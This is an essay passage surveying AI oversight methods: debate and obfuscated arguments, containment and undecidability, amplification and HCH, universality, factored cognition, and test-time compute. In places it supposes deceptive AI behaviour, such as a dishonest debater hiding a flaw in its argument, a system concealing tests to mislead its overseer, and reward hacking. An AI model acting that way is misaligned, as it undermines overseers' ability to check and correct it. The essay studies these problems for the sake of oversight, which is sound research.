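This works only if a person could, with enough time, have checked the whole argument. The debate gives the judge the benefit of a very long check in the time a short one takes, but it doesn't let the judge establish anything that unlimited time wouldn't. If an action depends on ideas that no written argument could get across to a person, this kind of debate doesn't help.

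The theorem for uncertain human judgements also requires that small errors in predicting what people would say don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of reaching a given conclusion must shift by at most K points, where K is a fixed number. The judge's work grows with K², so the method saves little of it if K is large.

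A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the procedure in the paper calls for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The proof only had to show that the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce it a lot. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a few minutes of a person's time will be enough.

Writing out every step also takes a lot of work. A system that writes software would have to document why each piece of its code works. A debater would have less work if it stated only its main claims and broke down whichever one its opponent disputed, as in the debate about primes. But in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious flaw in this approach, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

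*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with an example about factoring. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two 300-digit primes is itself prime. It divides the 300-digit numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows this is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to win, the opponent has to pick a range that contains a factor, and it can do little better than guess. If the debater divides the chosen range into ten again each round, the chance that the opponent's sixth choice still contains a factor is only about two in a million.

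The judge can't fix this by changing who wins when the opponent finds no mistake. If the debater wins, false arguments succeed whenever their flaws are well hidden. If the opponent can win just by insisting that there is a mistake somewhere, true arguments fail too. Giving the judge more time wouldn't help much either, because the judge could check any single number but doesn't know which one. More time would help the opponent only if it were enough to factor the number.

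In *prover-estimator debate*, the method the 2025 paper proposes, the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into several smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question a person can judge. If the prover was right about the direction, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error.

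Suppose the prover makes ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can reject the whole argument while giving each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides its mistake in the same way in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. So a prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument can't benefit from it.

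Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover knows the answers to all its smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, even one whose argument is unstable or has a hidden flaw, some estimator wins on average without using much more computing power than the prover.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, so a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the claim. A recipe in which all 100 reactions must work has ρ = 100. Even with only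 a 1% doubt about each reaction, the recipe could be certain to fail, if exactly one reaction will go wrong and each is equally likely to be the one.

The method rejects a true claim if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could happen often, because much of mathematics and engineering depends on long arguments in which every step has to be correct. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims the prover makes at once. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims per round, which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

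The original version of this theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected it. The guarantees above come from the July 2026 version.

A developer would need more than a theorem to rely on debate. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, lists four claims that the developer would have to support:

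- Training has made the system good at debating.
- A system that is good at debating is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest once people start using it.
- It will work in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly help with the claim about honesty, and only under the conditions they assume.

### Programs that nobody can predict

Another argument is that no checker could succeed, whatever the exchange. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would contain every program that a universal Turing machine can run, with input that might be as complex as the state of the world. They argue that strict containment would require simulating such a program, and that this is infeasible in theory and in practice.

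The difficulty goes back to Turing's proof that no procedure can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it would ever cause harm. To find out whether a harmless program stops, they could add a final instruction that releases a poison. The new program would cause harm if and only if the original one stops, so their procedure would solve the halting problem. Since that's impossible, no such procedure exists, and computer scientists call the question *undecidable*.

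But an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program over unlimited time. It can find out what a program will do in its next million steps by running an isolated copy for that many steps, provided it also has the program's input. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes short time horizons as a "decidable island" where a safety check is possible.

Many individual programs behave in ways that are easy to judge even over unlimited time, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. An overseer could accept only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would reject some safe programs, but it would never have to solve an undecidable problem.

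Undecidability also has little to do with the capability gap. A few lines of code could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open a valve if they found one. The program isn't intelligent, yet mathematicians don't know whether it would ever open the valve. Alfonseca's argument would apply just as well to a brilliant overseer with a simple machine, so it gives no particular reason to doubt a weak overseer. Extra time can't remove the limit either. Someone watching the program may one day see the valve open, but if it never opens, they can't learn that by watching.

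Bounded checks also have limitations. Running a copy of the overseen system takes as much computing as running the original, and the overseer still needs to know what the outputs would cause in the world, which was also the main difficulty with exhaustive search. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a checker with too few resources cannot detect some properties of a program.

### The price of reaching agreement

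Even a completely honest system would have to exchange information with its overseer. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much. In this model, N agents, who may be people or AI systems, start with different views about M tasks. They exchange messages until their estimates for each task are within ε of one another, with high probability. The first version of the paper proves that this can require at least on the order of

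M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however intelligent the agents are.

One overseer and one system don't need to communicate much. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 27,000 bits for 1,000 tasks and a tolerance of 1%, or roughly a page of text. The number of agents matters more, because the communication required grows with its square. A hundred agents would need 2,500 times as much as two.

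The size of each task is a bigger obstacle. A situation described by fifty yes-or-no facts can take 2⁵⁰ forms, about a million billion. The resources needed by the methods Nayebi analyses grow in proportion to this number even if the agents have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, the resources needed can grow exponentially with the number of forms. In one case, Nayebi finds that a known method of reaching agreement could take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, though a better method could need far fewer.

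Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, also concludes that if the number of situations is large and the overseer can sample only some of them, *reward hacking* (getting good marks without doing what the overseer wanted) is inevitable somewhere. The overseer will rarely see the unusual situations in which a mistake does the most damage.

Extra time helps with this up to a point. Suppose the overseer samples situations at random, and one in a million is dangerous. After 10,000 samples, it has a 1% chance of having seen a dangerous one. With 100 times as long, it can take a million samples, and its chance rises to 63%. But if only one situation in a trillion is dangerous, a million samples give it a one-in-a-million chance. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating on situations that matter for safety instead of sampling evenly, which is sensible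 if the overseer knows which situations those are.

These bounds are about agreement, which is more than an overseer usually needs. The laboratory overseer doesn't have to agree with the system about a thousand other things before refusing to let it make a nerve agent. Agreement isn't enough for safety either, since the overseer and the system could both be wrong. The bounds are better evidence that an overseer must choose what to check than that it can't check anything.

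### What the exchange can do that time can't

In most of these results, the checker gains more from what it can get the other side to do than from its own speed. The colour-blind man needs a friend who answers questions, and the judge of a trillion-step computation needs an opponent who points to the mistake. Time still matters, but often it is the opponent who needs it. In an obfuscated argument, a slow judge whose opponent could factor the number would do better than a judge a million times faster whose opponent could not.

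The theorems are much less helpful when nobody has specified what counts as a correct answer. The debate about primes ends with a number that either is prime or isn't, but a debate about a drug might end with whether a particular study shows that the drug is safe for the liver. Doubly-efficient debate can include this question only by treating the human raters' answer as correct. If most toxicologists would miss a flaw in the study, the debater who predicts that they will miss it wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work if the judge is wrong about some questions.

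Some questions can't be answered yet. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same is true of an untested compound's effect on the liver.

Other questions depend on concepts that people use but can't define. Whether a drug does more good than harm depends on how much pain is worth an extra month of life, and on how to combine trials, case reports and a doctor's experience. Irving and colleagues worry that a good argument might combine such evidence in a way the judge has never learned. The debater would then have to persuade the judge that the method is sound, and that claim might not reduce to a small final step the judge could check.

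## Can many short spans of weaker thinking add up to stronger thinking?

In amplification, the overseer gets help from copies of itself, whereas a judge in a debate gets help from systems that may be far more capable than the judge. A person splits a question that is too hard for her into smaller ones, hands each to a copy of herself, and combines the answers. The copies can split their own questions in the same way.

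*Capability amplification* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gives an example. A person working with a question-answering system wants to find out whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, which the system can't answer. She asks it how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. It answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms for the last two, so she concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The system already had the facts, but she had to work out which smaller questions would settle the larger one.

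Now suppose a toxicologist has to decide whether the laboratory's compound is safe for the liver. She has an hour, and can put ten sub-questions to copies of herself. Each copy also has an hour and can consult ten more, down to five levels below her. The number of people involved is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

and together they do 111,111 hours of work, or about 56 working years. If everyone sends out all ten questions at once, the toxicologist has her answer in six hours, because any chain from her to the bottom of the tree contains only six people.

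Nobody can copy a toxicologist 111,110 times, so Christiano would use copies of an AI model instead. The model answers a question in one second, and a person has a day to produce a better answer by consulting it up to 86,400 times in a row. Developers then train a new model to do in a second what she and the old model did in a day, and repeat the process. If the new model fully matched their work, each consultation in the second round would provide a day's work, and she could get 237 years of work in one day.

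The overseer in each round is therefore meant to be more capable than the model in training. Amplification is designed to keep the model from surpassing its overseer, whereas Leong's fast overseer has to oversee a model more capable than itself.

If the levels go on forever, the result is *HCH*, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Each person can consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies. Nobody could build this, but Christiano uses it to look for the limits of amplification, because if HCH can't do something, no number of rounds of amplification will do it either.

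### Wide trees and long chains

The tree produces an answer quickly because its chains of thought are short. The people in it work a total of 111,111 hours, but no conclusion rests on more than six hours of successive thinking. If they instead asked their questions one at a time, each building on the earlier answers, a line of thought could run through all 111,111 hours, but the toxicologist would wait more than 12 years. Copies running at a thousand times normal speed would cut the wait to under five days.

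In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that time is useful mostly because it allows this kind of depth. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because one had to come before the other. He notes that Intel could have afforded more researchers but hadn't doubled their number to produce new chips twice as fast. He infers that the company expected its best future ideas to depend on ideas it didn't have yet.

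Computers are extremely good at depth. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one statement every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² statements in a row. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day. These steps are much simpler than statements, but the comparison shows why a fast AI overseer might do things that a large committee can't.

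Yudkowsky's evidence about groups of people is mixed. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Five strong young players and masters advised them. Yudkowsky judged that the team played far better than its best individual members, which is encouraging for amplification, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov read the team's discussions during the game, and he thought this weakened the evidence substantially.

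Yudkowsky also thinks that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. But he mostly blames the way people organise science, and doesn't expect the same problems in a single AI system that spreads onto more hardware. One of Kasparov's opponents couldn't analyse a position and then copy her state of mind into a hundred teammates, but a developer can do something close to this by starting a hundred copies of an AI model from the same saved state. So groups of people may be a poor guide to groups of AI copies. In the toxicologist's tree, though, the copies share only questions and answers, so they have much the same problem as human teammates.

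### Ideas that don't fit into one span

Christiano describes a case that would be hard for amplification. Suppose the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, each copy lasts one day, and the person being copied has never learned calculus. She may not be able to understand general relativity in that time. The copies would then have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understands, with the understanding somehow spread across all of them. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem".

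Yudkowsky doubts that such teams could do it. In a critique that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2018 with Christiano's replies, he asks how people who last a day, and can get from arithmetic to algebra in that time, would invent *Hessian-free optimisation*. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives. A beginner can think of a single second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knows of no comparable picture that would let a beginner use the whole method in a design. He thinks only someone who understood calculus would come up with such a picture anyway.

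He concludes that the team could succeed only by carrying out a program that none of its members understood, as Bostrom's poodles did.

External memory is the natural remedy. In the fullest version of Christiano's scheme, the copies share a large memory, send one another pointers to places in it, and run programs on its contents. But a newcomer still has to read what the others wrote. Suppose people take ten-minute turns at a problem, and reading the notes takes a tenth as long as the work behind them. The first person makes ten minutes of progress. The second reads for one minute and adds nine minutes of progress. Ten people make 65 minutes of progress, and it takes 44 people to make 99. The total can't pass 100 minutes, because reading the notes would then take the whole ten-minute turn.

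Longer turns raise the limit in proportion, so hour-long turns allow 600 minutes of progress. Notes that are ten times quicker to read raise the limit tenfold. The limit also matters less if the problem divides into separate parts, since each person then reads only the notes on her own part. General relativity is difficult for a team of beginners because most of it depends on the same few ideas, which everyone working on it has to learn first.

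Christiano calls a barrier that amplification can't cross an *obstruction*. It divides the possible ways of answering questions into a weaker group and a stronger group, such that no amplified member of the weaker group is as good as any member of the stronger one. In his example, a person hears a string of digits, one per second, and reacts with yes or no. Her reaction depends on the whole string, and nobody can work it out except by asking her. If the whole procedure lasts N seconds, it can't reveal her reaction to a string of N + 1 digits.

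This matters a great deal if her reactions contain information about how to make accurate predictions, but little if they are arbitrary. An experienced toxicologist might need two hours with a set of tissue slides before she notices that something is wrong. If each copy has one hour and sees half the slides, perhaps none of them notices.

The hope behind amplification is that people are above some threshold of ability past which nothing important stops a large enough team from carrying out any reasoning that works. Christiano concedes to Yudkowsky that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. But he doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to "eventually converge to good enough answers" to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time.

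Yudkowsky believes a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he is less hopeful about short spans. He understood the plan to allow each simulated person only a day, because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a month. He also understood that the first copies would be less able than an average person, and he isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

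Rohin Shah makes a similar distinction in a comment on Christiano's post. He is fairly optimistic that a person thinking for a long time could reach what we would now call superhuman performance, but he notes that amplification requires her to think in a particular structured way. The distinction seems right, because much of the case for extra time depends on a mind keeping what it has learned, and a team of short-lived copies has to do that through its notes.

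Christiano doubts that an overseer could avoid these problems by only checking arguments. He thinks that if people could reliably evaluate arguments too complicated for any one of them, they would find it much easier to create such arguments together, so he suspects that the gap between the two tasks is "only superficial". This may be too quick, since finding a large number's factors can be much harder than checking them. But he is probably right that checking a claim about relativity, like writing the textbook, first requires somebody to grasp the ideas.

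### Knowing what the overseen system knows

Even a team that could eventually answer any question might be no good at oversight. The system it oversees could know today that a compound destroys the liver, while the team needs another thousand years to find out. The overseer needs to be at least as well informed as the system at the time of the decision.

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a standard of this kind. It calls a question-answering system universal if the system is better informed than any computation it has to judge, when given resources suited to that computation. Deutsch's universality is instead about what a mind could explain given time. Christiano is mainly interested in an overseer only slightly more powerful than the computation, so one given a thousand years of extra thought wouldn't normally qualify.

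To define "better informed", he imagines a third party who hears about both sets of beliefs. Write 𝔼 for her expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the system's. The overseer *dominates* the system if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about what the two believe,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In other words, she goes by the overseer's beliefs rather than the system's, whatever she learns about both. Suppose the overseer estimates the risk of liver damage at 5% and the system's estimate is 60%. If she still says 5% after hearing both figures, the overseer passes the test. If the 60% figure changes her mind, the overseer may have missed something that the system's estimate takes into account.

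The standard also covers beliefs the system never reports, because a system trying to mislead its overseer won't report them. Christiano would infer such beliefs from behaviour, as one can infer from a chess program's move that it expects a certain line of play to win. If the laboratory system kept one compound out of every liver test, the overseer would have to consider what the system expected those tests to show. A universal overseer would account for anything a reasonable method of this sort could reveal. If the system then planned to trick the overseer, the third party wouldn't expect the plan to work.

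An overseer could keep up with some systems more easily than others. If training produces a model that predicts liver damage from a few axioms about chemistry, the overseer can check how well the axioms explain the training data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the same deductions. A model that simulates a liver atom by atom is harder to follow. The overseer might be able to repeat the simulation, but it also needs to know which movements of atoms amount to a damaged cell. Christiano suggests searching for rules that connect the behavior of atoms to the state of cells, and keeping those that explain the data.

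He doesn't think any of his practical candidates, including versions of debate and HCH that can look inside the overseen system, is plausibly universal without an additional mechanism. He also expects people to behave badly when they receive arbitrarily complicated messages, so he would restrict each person to a set of inputs small enough that she can be relied on. But the restriction also cuts her off from knowledge she could use only on longer inputs, as it did with the toxicologist and her slides.

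### Good people in a system nobody understands

Yudkowsky's other objection concerns the team's intentions. Christiano had described to him people who live for a day, pass on one another's phone numbers, and don't know the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who speaks only English but follows written rules so well that the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese.

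Searle used the room to argue that such a system wouldn't really understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks that it could, but that the person inside can't express her own taste in restaurant orders, because she doesn't know that she is ordering food. He concludes that kind and honest people could similarly operate a machine that does terrible things, since they wouldn't know when to break the rules even if they were free to.

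Christiano replies that his argument doesn't assume a system made of good parts must be good. In his view, a system becomes dangerous only when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He agrees that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful search, and that amplification works only if a team can become more capable without doing so.

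Whether many short spans of weaker thinking can add up to stronger thinking depends largely on whether the work divides into pieces that people understand. If the toxicologist's copies each answer a question about enzymes or dosage that makes sense to them, someone can notice when an answer would lead to harm, but nobody can if the copies are only passing around symbols they don't understand. Even when each piece makes sense, dividing the work can hide a flaw from everyone, as in the obfuscated arguments that are a problem for debate.

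A related difficulty is that it is easier to check that something does its job than to check that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that can be tested on whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, but that might also make the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. Christiano would address this with a more capable overseer that can look inside the system it judges. Earlier rounds of amplification must produce that overseer, so a failure in any round threatens all the later ones.

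The copies themselves may also be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that imitating a mind exactly is harder than outperforming it. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI system that could faithfully imitate a person for a day might therefore be more capable than the person, and someone would have to trust it before using it as a component. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He hopes imperfect copies will be less competent but still not try to do harm.

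The need for speed limits what developers can do about all this. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed, the aim is to build AI assistants that can compete with ones built without regard to safety. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a method. A tree that spends 111,111 hours on one answer is therefore useful only during training, and the trained model has to retain most of the benefit while taking a small fraction of the time.

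### People and models working in pieces

When Yudkowsky asked how he could be persuaded about Hessian-free optimisation, Christiano suggested an experiment on simpler tasks, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI of 2018. Ought, a research organisation, was already trying something similar with people. It studied *factored cognition*, or dividing thinking into small parts that different people or machines can do separately.

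Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes two web applications for this. Mosaic required people to work through a tree of questions and answers, as in HCH. Relay didn't enforce that structure, because Ought wanted to see how people would divide the work if left to themselves. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists the relay experiment, in which people worked together in turns of about ten minutes on programming puzzles like those of Project Euler, an online collection of mathematical problems.

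Some steps suited the relay well. In the discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, one participant recalled that a puzzle about prime numbers clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The participant also said the experience had changed how they documented their own projects, to make them faster to resume.

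Other puzzles depend more on a single idea. One from Project Euler asks for the smallest cube whose digits have exactly five arrangements that are cubes. The answer has 12 digits, which can be arranged in up to about 120 million ways. Sorting the digits of each cube and looking for matches is much quicker than checking every arrangement, and it involves fewer than 10,000 cubes. Anyone who thinks of this can pass it on in a sentence, but if nobody does, the relay may spend many turns making a slow method slightly faster.

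Ought's relay was exploratory, intended mainly to give its organisers a sense of how hard this kind of collaboration is, and it can't settle the argument about HCH. HCH is a tree of thousands of copies of one person, whereas a relay is a single chain of different people. A relay could fail because the notes were poor, or succeed because one strong programmer had the important idea. Programming puzzles also have definite answers, while the toxicologist has no known answer to check against.

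Researchers have also tried decomposition on GPT-3, an early large language model. In EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, GPT-3 worked in small steps to do arithmetic tasks that it couldn't do all at once. This shows that breaking up a task can extend what a weak model can do. But people worked out long ago how to break arithmetic into steps, so the model didn't have to discover the method, which is the part Yudkowsky considers difficult.

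A better test would give equal computation to one long run, a relay of short runs that pass on notes, and a tree of sub-questions. If the relay needed three times as much computation but kept improving, a developer could pay for the extra computation. If it levelled off while the long run kept improving, the notes would be leaving out something that extra copies couldn't replace. For oversight, the task should be to find a flaw that a stronger model has hidden, since a team might be good at puzzles and still miss such a flaw.

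*AI R D Evaluation Report*, an older study from the research organisation METR, found that people gained more than AI agents from extra time on AI research tasks. People narrowly outscored the best agents when each had eight hours, and scored twice as high when each had 32 hours in total across several attempts. The agents weren't short of attempts, because they could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast. Newer agents may do much better, and the study didn't test handing work from one worker to another. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a hundred quick tries by a fast overseer are worth as much as one long effort.

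## How far does extra computing time carry a weaker AI model?

Organising people into relays and trees is slow and expensive. It is much easier to give a weak AI model more computing time per question and see how close it gets to a stronger one. In most of these experiments, the model produces an answer rather than judging someone else's.

A model can use extra test-time compute serially, by writing out more intermediate steps before it answers (researchers call this a longer *chain of thought*), or in parallel, by making many separate attempts from which a person or program picks one.

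### Why written steps help a fixed network

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and describes a long list of swaps. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer can name the right cup straight away for lists of every length. But if it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

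Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. It depends on how the number of written steps grows with n, the length of the question:

- If the number grows like log n, the steps add little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where they would help.
- If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can track the ball, or anything else that moves between a fixed number of states.
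- If it grows like a fixed power of n, transformers can answer exactly the questions in P, the class that efficient procedures can answer.

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The text serves as the machine's tape, giving the transformer the external memory that a closed system with finite memory lacks. With no limit on how much they write, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

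These results apply to idealised transformers and show only that suitable network settings exist, which training may not find. A model that never learned a workable method can write a million pages without solving the problem, much as Bostrom's poodles could run any program but needed someone to write it. So the theory removes one reason to expect a limit on what extra time can do, but it doesn't show that a particular model will keep improving.

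### One long chain or many short ones

On some problems, no practical number of short attempts can replace a long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, and found cases where it takes exponentially many short chains of thought to match one long one. Suppose a route has 20 forks with two branches each, and a short chain can examine only ten of them. It has to guess the other ten, and will get them all right an average of once in 1,024 tries.

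*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result on tasks with many consecutive steps. A model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count measures a model's size) answered each step several times without reasoning and took a majority vote, using as many tokens as a chain of thought would. Voting helped slightly, but much less than reasoning did.

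In other experiments, separate attempts worked better than extending a single one. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared ten separate solutions with up to 40 rounds of a model revising its own answer. For the same number of tokens, the separate solutions were much more likely to include a correct one. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that small reasoning models did better with several parallel chains of reasoning than with instructions to keep thinking.

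The difference probably comes from what the extra steps do. At a fork in a route, the next step depends on the result of the previous one. A model rereading its finished answer may have nothing new to work with, while a fresh attempt at least gives it a chance to start differently.

### What training is worth in extra computing

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) made an early measurement of the trade-off between training compute and test-time compute, the computing used during play. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The networks chose moves with the help of a search through possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much test-time compute. At that rate, a player with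 a hundredth of the training would need about 15 × 15 = 225 times as much test-time compute to play equally well.

The rate holds only over a limited range. When Jones gave a single network more and more search, its performance rose steeply and then levelled off. Hex, like Othello, suits search unusually well because its rules always determine who has won.

Three years later, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with language models on high-school competition mathematics. It compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2, given extra computing, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Both had the same total computing budget, including training.

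The smaller model's allowance depends on how much people use it, because the saving on training is spread over all its answers. Let M be the ratio of the models' sizes, and let R be the number of tokens a model generates in use divided by the number it reads in training. Training costs about three times as much per token as generating text, so the smaller model can spend

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as much on each answer as it would by answering once. For M = 14, that is about 16 times as much for a heavily used model (R = 22), but 258 times as much for a lightly used one (R = 0.16).

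The smaller model usually did better than the larger one on easy and medium questions, but on the hardest, extra computing helped very little and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues conclude that pretraining and test-time compute are not "1-to-1" exchangeable. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which the advantage of test-time compute shrinks as the task gets harder.

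"Hard" here means hard for the smaller model. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions by how often it got them right in 2,048 attempts, so the result is partly that extra computing helps most where the model already succeeds some of the time. Their comparison leaves out the computing used for those attempts. They also had to train the model specially to revise its answers and check its steps.

Exchange rates measured in arithmetic operations can also make long reasoning look more efficient than it is. *Kinetics* (2025) points out that these counts leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which can be the main bottleneck when a model runs.

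### The arithmetic of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses this formula to work out how to divide a budget between training and repeated attempts.

| Chance per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
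| 10% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated attempts can therefore turn a small chance of success per attempt into a large overall chance, but the number of attempts needed grows in inverse proportion to the chance per attempt. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding on any of them.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated attempts helped some models but not others. It measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% within 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. On competitive programming problems, a much smaller model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But none of the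 eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any of those programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

One of the Pythia models, with only 160 million parameters, raised its coverage of competition mathematics from 0.27% to 57%. Some of this gain is probably luck, because many of the answers are small whole numbers and 10,000 guesses will often include the right one. A working program is much harder to guess. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed at programming because they had seen less code in training.

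Repeated attempts with a weaker model can also cost less than a single attempt with a stronger one. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

### Small models against large ones since 2025

More recent work has found that extra computing time can make up for much larger differences in size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On the same set and on a harder one, AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model outscored two leading reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But a separate model scored each step of the small models' solutions, so the whole system was larger than the small model alone. The best way to use the extra time also varied with the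 model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

Such comparisons cover a narrow set of tasks. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons used mainly mathematics, often with two models from the same family. Some evidence comes from other fields. In image generation, *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) found that a smaller model with enough search can outperform a larger one without it.

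Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used longer and more practical tasks in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model 12 tasks that programs could score, ranging from formal proofs to finding ways to exploit software flaws. When the copies worked alone, taking the best of more results soon stopped helping. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate copies on ten of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. For the same money, the small teams beat a frontier model on half the tasks.

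Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. A copy working alone usually does poorly, so even the best of 100 results may not be very good. One large team does better on average but gives only one result. Ten small teams do better on average than lone copies and also give ten results to choose from. This is encouraging for amplification, which also depends on copies working together, though amplification usually has no program to score the result.

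The larger gains in these studies have mostly come on problems that the weaker model could already solve sometimes. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) says that each further problem often takes exponentially more computing, so performance levels off at any practical amount of computing.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if something can find it. Proof checkers can do this for formal mathematics, and tests can do it less reliably for software. For most other work, the checker will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

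Suppose a model is right in 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers are right, or about 17%. With a million attempts, there would be a hundred times as many of each, so the share would still be about 17%.

A better checker helps a great deal. If the checker accepted only 0.5% of wrong answers, 67% of the accepted answers would be right. A better model also helps. With the original checker and a model that is right 10% of the time, 69% of the accepted answers would be right.

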